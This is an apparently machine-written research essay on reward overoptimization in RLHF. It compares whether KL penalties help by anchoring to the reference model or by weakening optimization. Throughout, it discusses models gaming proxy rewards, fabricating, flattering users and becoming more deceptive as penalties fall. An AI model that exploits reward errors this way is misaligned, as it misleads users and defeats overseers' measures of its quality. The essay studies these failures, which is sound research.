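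Prior anchoring and weak optimization both predict that the true reward will rise and then fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, but those training responses came from the language model. In this setup, a model that moves away from the reference model also moves out of the range where the proxy is reliable, so we can't tell from the fall which of the two caused it.

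### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues swept the KL penalty in one reinforcement learning experiment, with a language model and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, and set it to zero in all the others. The gold scores of all the runs in the sweep fell on one curve when plotted against KL divergence. A higher penalty only made a run level off sooner, at a point an unpenalized run would also have passed through. They concluded that the penalty affected the gold score like early stopping does.

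Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm, which they mostly left at their defaults. PPO still limited each update in the unpenalized runs, and they did not know why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. Equal gold scores at equal KL divergence also don't show that the models gave similar responses, since two models can move equally far from the initial model in different directions.

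If RLHF works because the policy stays close to the reference model, the gold score should depend on the distance from that model, however a run reaches it. If it works because optimization is weak, a penalty and a shorter run should also have similar effects, since both leave the proxy less thoroughly optimized. At the same KL divergence, penalized runs had a higher proxy reward but the same gold score. More optimization, measured by proxy reward, therefore didn't lower the gold score at a fixed distance, which seems to favour closeness. But all of the extra proxy reward was error, so the gap between proxy and gold widened, as the weak-optimization explanation would predict. Which explanation the result favours depends on whether harm means a lower gold score or a larger gap.

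Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* contradicts the early-stopping result. It states that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, though training may need more steps to get there, but it cites no experiment for this. In Gao and colleagues' sweep, a higher penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance, and it widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Lambert's claim could still hold with other hyperparameters. Even then, it would not separate the prior's influence from that of weak optimization, because the penalty might help either by preserving the reference model's habits or by discouraging the rare responses on which the reward is most often wrong.

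*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) shows that the breakdown point isn't a fixed number of nats, even under reinforcement learning. Runs with several KL coefficients improved the gold reward consistently only near the reference model. A method that holds the model to the kinds of responses in the reward model's training data avoided overoptimization at larger KL divergences. This counts against the idea that distance itself causes overoptimization. The result could fit the weak optimization explanation, because the method may have kept the model from exploiting the reward's errors. But if the training responses came from the reference model, as in Gao and colleagues' setup, it could also fit the prior anchoring explanation, because the method would be another way of anchoring to that model.

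### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n

Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for the same gain, and it began to overoptimize at a higher KL divergence. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches close to the starting model, so its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step builds on the previous one, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

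Best-of-n uses KL divergence efficiently if the proxy rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution. The best of a thousand responses then scores on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, at a KL divergence of 5.9 nats from the reference model. The highest average possible at that KL divergence is 3.44, which the reward-tilted optimum reaches. If real rewards are at all like this, much of the extra KL divergence in reinforcement learning came from changes that the reward did not require.

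Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is unsuitable for comparing the amount of optimization across methods. Changes to the policy that don't affect the reward can still increase KL, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a good deal and add little KL. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling looked more alike, though not identical, when plotted against proxy reward instead. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first, but later reached a higher peak gold reward.

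The two methods peaked at different KL distances from the reference model, which is evidence against the simplest version of prior anchoring, in which behaviour breaks down at a fixed distance. It is weaker evidence against the view that a model should keep the reference model's habits in the respects that matter, because much of the KL distance in reinforcement learning may have come from harmless changes of style. Weak optimization fits the result better, provided that proxy reward is the right measure of optimization.

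### A larger language model

Gao and colleagues also compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, optimizing both against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. Both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although the researchers had expected the larger model to overoptimize sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same for both models. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

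This experiment is a limited test of prior anchoring. It used two base models with one reward, but both models belonged to the GPT-3 series, so they had learned from much the same text, and both had SFT on the same human demonstrations. A larger model predicts that text more accurately, but the people and behavior the text describes are much the same. Gao and colleagues similarly suggest that the extra size may only have helped the model fit the human demonstrations better.

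If flattery and bluff are about equally common in both models' priors, prior anchoring predicts peaks in about the same place. Weak optimization predicts this too, because both models were trained against the same proxy. Different peaks would not have distinguished the two explanations either, since a more capable model might find the proxy's errors faster. The comparison also covers only two model sizes, and size affects how well a model imitates its pretraining text, while the prior-anchoring explanation is about what that text contains.

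### Two algorithms across a range of coefficients

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) introduced KLQ, an alternative to PPO, in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* and compared the two across a range of KL coefficients. KLQ learns to predict how much reward, after the KL penalty, will follow each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and these predictions determine the model's probabilities through the formula for the optimum. They used both algorithms to train SFT versions of Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, to summarize forum posts and to reply in a conversation.

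The two algorithms reached similar proxy rewards at similar KL divergences on both tasks. The measurements were noisy, and the reward was sometimes lower at a higher KL divergence. That could not happen at the exact optimum, where reward and KL divergence rise together as the coefficient falls. Brown and colleagues attribute most of the irregularity to training noise. Both algorithms had the same starting model and the same reward on each task, so either explanation would predict curves this similar.

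The sweep had no gold reward, so it can't locate a breakdown point. As another check on quality, GPT-4o mini compared the two algorithms' responses to 32 prompts per task at each coefficient, and it chose KLQ's more often throughout. These comparisons were between algorithms at the same coefficient, so they don't show whether lowering the coefficient made either model worse. If the preference held up with more prompts, it would mean that two models with similar proxy rewards and KL divergences can still differ in quality, which neither explanation allows in its simple form.

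### Sweeps that measure safety and honesty

Whether a lower coefficient makes a model less honest or less safe depends on what the reward favours. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. Suppose that the reference model agrees with a false belief with probability p. At optimization strength λ = 1/β, the optimum agrees more often by

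p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(λ·r) over the reference model's agreeing responses, m₀ is the same average over its other responses, and Z is again the normalizing sum. The reference model supplies p, and m₁ and m₀ depend on the reward and on how hard training optimizes it.

If agreement earns extra reward, a sweep will show sycophancy rising as the penalty falls, but p is the same in every run.

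The formula also shows how a sweep can mislead if it ends too early. Under weak optimization, sycophancy rises only if agreeing responses have the higher average reward. If they don't, sycophancy can fall at first and then rise under strong optimization, because a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can come to dominate m₁.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that deceptive responses became more common as the KL coefficient fell in one setting with GRPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt). It reports a weaker trend in another setting and no significant trend with DPO, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The increase is equally consistent with the model drifting from a more honest starting point and with stronger optimization of a reward that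 sometimes favours deception.

In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made chat models safer than the reference models they started from by rewarding them for confidence, measured by how little uncertainty there was in each next-token prediction. The models had already been through safety training and were more confident when refusing harmful requests than when complying, so the reward favoured refusals even though nobody had labelled any response as safe. Training with this reward and a KL penalty raised the share of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) that one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, withstood from 84.3% to 99.1%. A model that refused everything would also do well on this measure, but Shen and colleagues report that scores in mathematics, coding and conversation held up.

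Moving away from the reference model therefore made these models safer. This contradicts the view that staying close to the reference model is always protective, but it is compatible with both explanations. On the prior-anchoring explanation, the reward may have strengthened a disposition the reference model already had. On the weak-optimization explanation, optimization pressure does harm only through the reward's errors, and this reward had few errors that a test of refusals would reveal.

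The clearest recent numbers come from supervised training, without any reward model. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) studies how a model trained on another model's outputs picks up traits that the outputs don't visibly express. One experiment varied the weight on a KL penalty:

| KL weight | Misaligned responses | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 26.3% | 99.2% |
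| 1.0 | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| 1.5 | 13.6% | 93.4% |
| 2.0 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
| 5.0 | 3.6% | 87.6% |

Prior anchoring would explain the middle column by the starting model's better behaviour. But the last column falls too, so the penalty also kept the model from learning the task. Perhaps the model learned less of everything, which would be the supervised counterpart of weak optimization. Another method in the same experiment penalized only movement in an internal signal associated with the trait, and only outside a tolerated band. It reduced misaligned responses to 6.5% with no loss of task accuracy. A model can evidently learn the task without most of the bad behaviour, but a general KL penalty separates the two imprecisely.

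### Training without a KL term

Many developers of reasoning models have removed the KL penalty, which should cause trouble if the penalty is what keeps models well behaved. Lambert lists GLM-5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi models from K2 to K3 among the recipes without one. His own team tested a small penalty for TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. The penalty made collapses in training less severe but lowered the reward, so the team left it out of the final recipe. However, most of these recipes train on tasks where a program can check the result, and Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty as of 2026.

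*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also cites successful reasoning recipes that don't use a KL penalty. It calls KL control a last-resort hedge because KL control limits how far the model can move but leaves the proxy's errors in place. The recipes show that useful reinforcement learning doesn't need an explicit penalty, which is evidence against anchoring by penalty, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

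Success without a KL penalty is not evidence against anchoring by starting point. With β at zero, the optimum of the objective would give only the highest-scoring responses, however unlikely they were under the reference model. Real runs stop well short of that optimum because they learn only from the model's own responses and end after a limited number of steps. Lambert also cites evidence that, even without a penalty, reinforcement learning tends to find solutions to a new task that are closest to the starting model in KL divergence. The prior could therefore have a large influence on a run even when the objective has no penalty for moving away from it.

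The recipes also don't show that strong optimization is safe. As Lambert notes, checkable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than learned ones. The reward may also be unrelated to the behaviour in question. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) proves that if success on a task is statistically independent of how safe a response is, the optimal model is as safe as the reference model. Otherwise, the covariance between success and safety limits how much safety can change. A model may therefore stay polite after a long run on mathematics problems because the reward never favoured rudeness. Some recipes also reward good conduct directly. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) sets every KL coefficient to zero but takes part of its reward from a separate model that judges whether responses are safe, so any resulting good behaviour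 is partly due to the reward.

Gao and colleagues' main experiments also had no KL penalty, and the true reward eventually fell. Those experiments optimized a learned imitation of human preferences, while most reasoning recipes reward verified answers. The base models, algorithms and run lengths differ too, so we can't credit the newer recipes' good results to a better prior.

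## Can optimization and distance be varied separately on one base model?

In a KL sweep, distance from the reference model and optimization of the proxy reward rise together. An experimenter can try to separate them without changing the base model in four main ways: moving the model without any reward, optimizing hard at a small distance, letting the model move far while keeping it where the reward model is reliable, or penalizing distance from a model other than the one training started from. These experiments mostly test a simple form of prior anchoring, in which behaviour gets worse because the model has moved away from a well-behaved reference model.

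### Moving the model without a reward

An experimenter could fine-tune the reference model on text unrelated to the reward, such as cooking forums or weather reports, and save copies at KL divergences of 2, 5 and 10 nats from the reference model. The experimenter could then compare each copy, on the same prompts, with a model that RLHF has moved to the same divergence. Both models in each comparison would have the same base model, SFT data and KL divergence, but only the RLHF model would have been trained to increase the proxy reward.

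If distance from the base model causes the misbehavior, the fine-tuned copies should start to misbehave at about the same KL divergence as the RLHF models. If exploiting the reward's errors causes it, the copies may become clumsier, but they should not flatter or fabricate more, and the gap between proxy and true reward should not widen.

Distance from the reference model need not do harm by itself. Suppose we restrict the reference model to a randomly chosen thousandth of all possible responses. As long as no single response was very likely, the restricted model is about log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the reference. That is further than best-of-n goes with a thousand samples, yet the average true reward should hardly change, because the responses were chosen without regard to quality. The covariance formula gives the same result, since tilting a model towards a quantity independent of the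 true reward does not change the average true reward.

A short move from the reference can also make a model much better or worse. In the earlier three-answer example, models 0.51 nats from the reference can have true values from about −0.22 to 1.00, compared with 0.60 for the reference. The experiment therefore tests only the direction in which training on cooking forums moves a network. Even if that direction is harmless, others may not be.

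No text is entirely neutral, either. Fine-tuning on insecure code made models express malice in unrelated conversations, so the experimenter should repeat the test with several kinds of text. Fine-tuning may also erase some of what the model learned in SFT. The model would then move away from the reference model but back towards the base model, and any damage would come from losing what it learned in SFT, not from moving away from the pretrained prior. A closer control is to run the same reinforcement learning algorithm with an irrelevant reward that the model can learn, such as the number of commas, after checking that this reward is uncorrelated with quality.

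A run without an explicit reward model can still optimize a reward, as DPO does. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* that the quality of models trained with DPO and similar methods also rises and then falls as KL divergence grows. During DPO training, the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses usually fall, so the model must be giving more probability to responses that no preference pair covered. The decline in quality could come from drift alone, but it could equally come from optimization, because DPO optimizes an implicit reward defined by the preference pairs.

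### Optimizing hard at a small distance

The opposite experiment holds the KL divergence from the reference model at a small value, such as 0.1 nats, and compares models with low and high proxy reward. If closeness to the reference model prevents bad behaviour, both groups should behave about as well as the reference. If optimization causes it, the models with higher proxy reward should behave worse.

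With an ordinary reward there is little room for this comparison, because the reward-tilted optimum already has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL divergence. The experiment needs a reward that is occasionally enormous. The heavy-tailed rewards of Kwa and colleagues are of this kind. Formally, a reward X is heavy-tailed if, for every s > 0,

exp(s·x) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞.

If the reference model's proxy rewards meet this condition and have a finite mean, then for any M and any positive ε, some model has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference model below ε. If true quality is light-tailed, such a model gains essentially nothing in true quality as ε approaches zero.

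The proof assumes that each new token is appended to the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Both are true of standard RLHF. This part of the argument doesn't require the error to be independent of quality.

For example, suppose that the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1, so that its average is 1.5. A response with an error above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion samples. A model that gives such responses once in a hundred times raises the average error by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. A model that gives responses with errors above a million once in 100,000 times raises the average by the same amount, at only 0.0003 nats. If the error instead had an exponential distribution with the same average, which is light-tailed, raising the average by 15 would require at least 7.6 nats.

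Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is catastrophic in the sense that the optimization achieves nothing, though the model's usual behaviour may still be fine. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of d nats changes the probability of any set of responses by at most √(d/2), so at 0.0003 nats, no kind of response can become more than about 1.2 percentage points more common. A very small KL divergence therefore keeps the model's ordinary behaviour close to the reference model's, as prior anchoring would predict, even when the proxy reward is enormous. But it doesn't rule out rare and severe failures. A response that occurs once in 100,000 times would reach many users of a popular assistant, but a test on a few hundred prompts would almost certainly miss it.

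The result doesn't depend on using KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also analyse a filter that keeps only responses scoring above a threshold, much as best-of-n does when n is large. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the kept responses returns to the reference model's average as the threshold rises, because error then accounts for almost every extreme score. Average quality keeps rising if the error is independent, its tail is light enough, and quality has no upper limit.

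This more hopeful result depends heavily on the error being independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Responses within one standard deviation of average quality get a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others get no error. The reward model is right on average at every level of quality, and its errors are light-tailed. But strict enough filtering for high scores yields mediocre responses, because the highest scores go to those with large positive errors.

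Kwa and colleagues checked two real reward models for heavy tails: a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium-sized one, Starling 7B-alpha. The small model's scores for random token sequences looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from the chat model Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for 30,000 random sequences were harder to interpret because of an outlier, but one standard estimate of the tail was consistent with light tails. The Llama responses are more relevant because few models write random tokens. Deliberate search did find high-scoring strings, but they were useless as exploits because Llama would almost never write them, with a probability of about exp(−1,340) for the best one.

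This evidence is about scores, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings. Kwa and colleagues note that Gao and colleagues found overoptimization in OpenAI's reward models, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. They think the most likely reason is that the errors depend on quality, though OpenAI's reward models might also have had heavier tails than the open ones.

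Kwa and colleagues expect that training on a heavy-tailed reward would more likely raise reward and KL divergence together, perhaps with some true improvement. They are more worried about runs that hold the KL divergence at a target, as some of Ziegler and colleagues' did. Once the average reward is large, a model that can't move further from the reference gains more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its other responses good. An experimenter could check this by adding a huge bonus for some rare phrase to an ordinary reward and training at several KL targets. The experimenter would have to confirm that the proxy reward rose, because a model that never found the phrase would look safe only by failing to optimize the reward.

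### Travelling far where the reward model is reliable

If the reward's errors are the problem, a model should be able to move far from its starting point safely as long as it writes responses that the reward model can score accurately. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* tests this with behaviour-supported policy optimization (BSPO), which keeps the starting model and proxy reward of ordinary training but limits which tokens the model can benefit from using.

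BSPO's reward model scores responses and also learns to predict the next token in the responses it was trained on. BSPO counts a token as supported if its predicted probability is above 0.0001. During reinforcement learning, the algorithm treats an unsupported token as if it led to the worst possible outcome and leaves the rewards for supported tokens unchanged. In theory, training then converges to the best model that uses only supported tokens, however far that model is from the reference.

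The experiments started from Alpaca-7B and used a reward model based on Llama3-8B as the gold standard. This gold model labelled 30,000 examples to train proxy reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. During ordinary PPO training, the share of responses containing unsupported tokens grew. In one run, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons (guessing would give 50%) when responses contained only supported tokens, and on 58.1% when they contained unsupported ones. The corresponding figures were 71.6% and 62.3% in a second run, and 74.8% and 59.0% in a third.

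With BSPO the gold reward kept rising throughout training for all three proxies, while most of the other methods overoptimized. This held even at KL divergences where the ordinary penalty had failed. The researchers also ran a version without a gold model, in which GPT-4o compared responses in place of people. These are the shares of comparisons that each method won against the starting model:

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
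|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score from an ensemble of reward models | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

BSPO's success far from the reference model counts against the simple form of prior anchoring and fits weak optimization. A supporter of prior anchoring can still reply that BSPO replaces one anchor with another. The preference data came from the public dataset UltraFeedback and weren't sampled from Alpaca-7B for the experiment, so the supported region extends beyond the neighbourhood of the reference model. But the responses are mostly from ordinary assistants, and restricting a model to tokens they would use is a kind of anchoring to decent text. Testing this reply would require a reward model that is accurate on text from a bad character, to see whether BSPO still produces good behaviour when indecent responses are also supported.

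The extra distance may also be less impressive than it looks. KL divergence adds up over tokens, and the runs with a KL penalty produced shorter responses, so length may account for some of the difference. The published algorithm also allows an ordinary KL penalty alongside the new restriction, although the paper reports that the comparison was fair. The restriction applies to single tokens, so a fabricated reference made of common words may pass it easily. The proxy also still misjudged about a quarter of the comparisons between supported responses, and with longer training, the policy might have learned to exploit those errors.

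### Separating the starting model from the penalty's target

Ordinary runs can't separate anchoring by penalty from anchoring by starting point because, as Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes, the standard penalty measures distance from the model that training started from. But a developer can use a different model for each role. Suppose a developer makes two SFT models from one base model, A with honest example responses and B with some flattering ones mixed in. Four runs with the same reward model, coefficient and number of steps would then separate the roles:

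| | Penalty towards A | Penalty towards B |
|---|---|---|
| Start from A | ordinary run | crossed run |
| Start from B | crossed run | ordinary run |

If the penalty anchors the model, the columns should differ, and models penalized towards A should flatter less wherever they started. If the starting point anchors it, the rows should differ. If weak optimization explains most of RLHF's success, the four runs should start to deteriorate after about the same amount of optimization, though they may begin at different levels of flattery.

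The formula for the optimum contains only the penalty's reference model, so after unlimited training the result would depend on that model and not on the starting model. Real runs stop sooner, and in them both models can exclude responses. As *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, the penalty excludes any response to which the reference model gives zero probability. The starting model in practice excludes responses that it never writes.

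Crossed runs, which start from one model (A) and penalize distance from another (B), can mislead because the penalty is already positive at the first step. Even with a constant reward, a long enough run would end at B. The model would have learned to imitate B, which is different from being restrained by it. The experimenter should therefore include crossed runs with a constant reward and record the distance from both models throughout.

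*KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) studies penalties towards several models at once. If A receives a share w of the penalty and B the rest, the optimum is proportional to A(x)^w · B(x)^(1−w) · exp(r(x)/β). An experimenter could make the experiment more gradual by raising w in small steps, starting from the same model every time.

An experiment similar to the crossed runs comes from Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained two SFT models with DPO, one based on Mistral 7B and the other, Tulu 2, based on Llama 2 7B. As the model from which DPO measures distance, they used either the starting model itself or one of two stronger chat models. The scores are win rates, in per cent, against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2, a test of following instructions, with a correction for length. Each is the best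 result over several coefficients:

| Starting model | Before DPO | Itself as target | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as target | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, after SFT | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

The target's effect depends on the starting model. The newer Mistral model was the best target for one starting model and the worst for the other, whose training broke down completely at the lower coefficients. Liu and colleagues suggest that a target has to be similar to the model being trained. The best coefficient rose from 0.01 or 0.02 when the model was its own target to 1.0 with the most suitable stronger target. With the Mistral target, the Mistral-based model almost exactly matched the target's own score of 20.55, so it may mainly have learned to imitate the target. Neither starting model came close to the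 Llama target's own score of 34.40.

Liu and colleagues also removed the reference model from the objective. They prove that this amounts to rewarding randomness in the responses, which is the same as penalizing distance from a model that gives every text equal probability and so contains no information about language. The Mistral-based model still improved from 7.57 to 12.84, though its responses were about twice as long as with ordinary DPO. Its fluency must have come mostly from its starting weights, which supports the idea that the starting point anchors the model.

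These scores measure answer quality, so we can't tell from them whether any of the models became more dishonest. The best coefficients also differed between targets, so the models being compared weren't equally optimized. And because DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, what the starting model happens to write can't limit training as it does in reinforcement learning, so these results probably understate the influence of the starting point.

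Another way to separate the roles is to keep the starting model and let the target follow the model in training. Gorbatovski and colleagues did this with DPO and two related methods, either moving the target part of the way towards the current model at every step or replacing it with the current model at intervals. They measured distance as the KL divergence of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model from its original SFT model. GPT-4 rated responses to 150 provocative prompts for qualities including correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness. At small distances, models trained with fixed and moving targets had similar ratings. At larger distances, the models with a fixed target deteriorated first, and those with a moving target had higher ratings at the same KL divergence.

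The gains were also large on a general benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where replacing the target at intervals raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama 3 8B trained with DPO from 18.2% to 27.7%. Results from direct comparisons between responses were less consistent. On one dialogue task, a 6.9-billion-parameter model whose target moved at every step lost to ordinary DPO slightly more often than it won.

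If these models stayed good because they were pulled back toward the original SFT model, weakening that pull should have harmed them. At the exact optimum, moving the reference model is equivalent to lowering the coefficient, but Gorbatovski and colleagues report that lowering the coefficient did not give comparable results. The route the model takes evidently matters as well as the distance. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports a similar result with a learned reward model. In runs of 1,500 steps with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, resetting the reference model less often gave a higher gold reward at the same KL divergence.

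Both BSPO and the moving targets produced models that were further from the reference model and better than those that stayed closer. KL distance itself therefore probably doesn't make overoptimized models worse, although moving a model without a reward would test this more directly. Neither comparison shows whether a model pretrained on more flattery and fraud would have broken down sooner, because Alpaca-7B's pretraining text was the same in every BSPO run, and Pythia's was the same under fixed and moving targets. The four runs with A and B have the same limitation, because those two models differ only in their SFT. Liu and colleagues used starting models with different base models, but these also differed in their SFT data, so the base model's contribution can't be isolated there either. Measuring that contribution requires changing the base model while keeping the rest of the training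 comparable.

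## How can optimization be held fixed when the base model changes?

In a matched design, an experimenter trains several base models that differ in one part of their pretraining text, keeps the SFT data and reward model the same, and optimizes each model at several levels. Deciding what counts as the same level is difficult because models trained with the same KL coefficient can end at very different KL divergences from their reference models, and vice versa. A poor choice of what to match can hide a large effect of the pretraining text.

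### The matched design

The base models should have the same architecture, size and amount of training text. In two of them, the experimenter replaces a small share of that text, say 5%. One gets conversations in which advisers flatter people and bluff about things they don't know. The other gets conversations on the same subjects in which the advisers admit their ignorance. A third base keeps the ordinary text. Replacing text is better than filtering it out, because filtering also removes information about whatever the flatterers were discussing. Pretraining several models from scratch is expensive, so the experimenter could make the replacement during midtraining, a late, short stage of pretraining on selected data. The results would then apply only to text that a model learns late.

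A separate run for each combination of three bases, six levels of optimization and three random seeds would take 54 runs, but the experimenter can get the same curves with less compute. A reinforcement learning run without a KL penalty passes through many levels, so its checkpoints can supply a whole curve. For best-of-n, one large pool of samples from each base is enough. At each level the experimenter records the proxy reward, the true reward, the KL divergence and how often the outputs contain specific faults such as fabrication.

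*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) follows part of this plan for reasoning problems. It fixes post-training at 200,000 samples of difficult problems and varies the proportion of moderately hard problems in pretraining. Every base model therefore gets the same post-training recipe, which is enough to test whether pretraining helps reinforcement learning succeed. But a single recipe gives only one point on each base model's curve, so finding breakdown points also requires varying the amount of optimization.

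### A second base model

The three-answer example shows how much a base model can matter. In the original version, the reference model gave the exploiting answer, a confident fabrication, one time in a thousand. Call the base behind it K. Now suppose the same SFT, applied to another base, M, produces a reference model that fabricates one time in a million. It still gives honest answers with probability 0.6, and evasive answers almost all the rest of the time. The rewards and true values are unchanged. Both reference models have an average true value of about 0.60, so an ordinary test before RLHF would hardly distinguish them.

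| β | Base K: true value | Base M: exploiting | Base M: KL (nats) | Base M: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.00001 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.00008 | 0.26 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | −3.99 | 0.005 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 0.125 | −5.00 | 0.937 | 12.74 | −4.62 |

The model from base M does better than the model from base K whether the two are matched on β or on distance moved. At β = 0.25, M's model has moved 0.48 nats and has a true value of 0.96, while K's has moved 5.36 nats and its true value has fallen to −3.99. When both have moved about 0.5 nats, which takes β = 0.25 for M and β = 0.5 for K, the true values are 0.96 and 0.46.

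The point where exploiting overtakes honesty follows from the formula for the optimum. Let p_honest and p_exploit be the two answers' probabilities in the reference model, and r_honest and r_exploit their proxy rewards. At strength λ = 1/β, the ratio of the two answers' probabilities is

π(exploit) / π(honest) = (p_exploit / p_honest) · exp(λ · (r_exploit − r_honest)).

Setting the ratio to 1 and taking logarithms gives

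λ* = ln(p_honest / p_exploit) / (r_exploit − r_honest).

In the example the difference in reward is 2, so λ* = ½ · ln(p_honest / p_exploit). This is about 3.2 for K (β = 0.31) and 6.7 for M (β = 0.15). Both use the same reward model, so the prior alone determines how much more optimization M can undergo than K before it mostly fabricates.

However, the protection grows only with the logarithm of the odds, so making fabrications a thousand times rarer in the reference model only about doubled λ*. A better reward model could have helped K nearly as much. If it had scored the fabrication at 2 instead of 3, the denominator would have been 1 and λ* would have risen to 6.4. Supporters of weak optimization can fairly say that the size of the reward error matters as much as the prior here.

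True value starts to fall well before exploiting overtakes honesty, because one fabrication costs more than one honest answer gains. By the covariance formula, the peak comes where the true value and the proxy reward have zero covariance. Writing h, e and x for the current probabilities of honest, evasive and exploiting answers, the covariance is

h·e − 12·h·x − 15·e·x.

Each term multiplies the difference in true value between two kinds of answer by their difference in proxy reward. For K, the sum reaches zero near β = 0.92, when evasive answers are still about 15 times as common as exploiting ones. For M, it reaches zero near β = 0.29, when they are still about 12 times as common. M's breakdown point therefore comes at roughly three times K's optimization strength.

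### Choosing what to match

An experimenter could match the two bases on the KL coefficient, the KL divergence, the gain in proxy reward, the number of samples in best-of-n, or the number of training steps and the data used in them. The number of steps has no effect on the optimum, so the example can't illustrate it. For the other four, the true values are:

| Matched on | Base K | Base M |
|---|---|---|
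| KL coefficient of 0.25 | −3.99 | 0.96 |
| KL divergence of about 0.5 nats | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Proxy gain of 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Proxy gain of 2.06 | −3.99 | −3.97 |
| Best-of-n with n = 1,000 | −2.79 | 0.99 |

Matching on a large proxy gain makes the effect of the base almost disappear. Honest answers earn a proxy reward of 1 and evasive ones earn 0, so a model can average more than 1 only by fabricating. Any two models that average 2.66 must fabricate about equally often, whatever their base. Their bases still mattered, because M needed β = 0.13 to reach that average, while K reached it at β = 0.25. The base influences the proxy gain, so matching on the gain removes the part of the base's effect that works through it. Comparing two blood-pressure drugs only among patients who ended the trial with equal blood pressure would be the same mistake.

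KL divergence has a milder version of the same problem. If M moved the 5.36 nats that K moves at β = 0.25, its true value would be about −1.5, which is better than K's but much worse than the 0.96 M reaches at that β. KL divergence is still a useful axis for a graph, but it is less suitable for defining equal optimization because the base affects how far a given amount of pressure moves the model.

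The KL coefficient doesn't have this defect, since the experimenter sets it before training. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* explains that the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty jointly define the target distribution, so the two models have different targets even at the same coefficient. K moved further because its reference model fabricated more often, which is the effect the experiment is meant to detect. A supporter of weak optimization might object that K was optimized more, since it moved further at the same coefficient, but both runs had the same reward and the same penalty per nat of KL divergence.

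Equal coefficients apply equal pressure only when rewards are on the same scale. Ziegler and colleagues rescale rewards using the reference model's responses, which suits comparisons of reward models on one base but can distort comparisons across bases. If one base's responses have scores twice as spread out as another's, rescaling each base separately divides the first base's rewards by twice as much, which halves its λ without changing β. The experimenter should instead calculate one pair of rescaling constants from the pooled responses of all the bases and use it throughout.

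### Equal steps, unequal speeds

Most experiments with several base models give each one the same data and number of steps, but this doesn't produce equal optimization. For instance, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the larger model had a lower KL divergence after the same number of steps.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect such differences. It defines reward variance as the variance of the reward over a model's responses to one prompt. If the starting model's likely responses all score about the same, the rewards provide little information about which ones the model should write more often. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount has a lower bound that grows with the inverse cube root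 of the average reward variance. Other things being equal, reducing the variance by a factor of eight doubles this bound.

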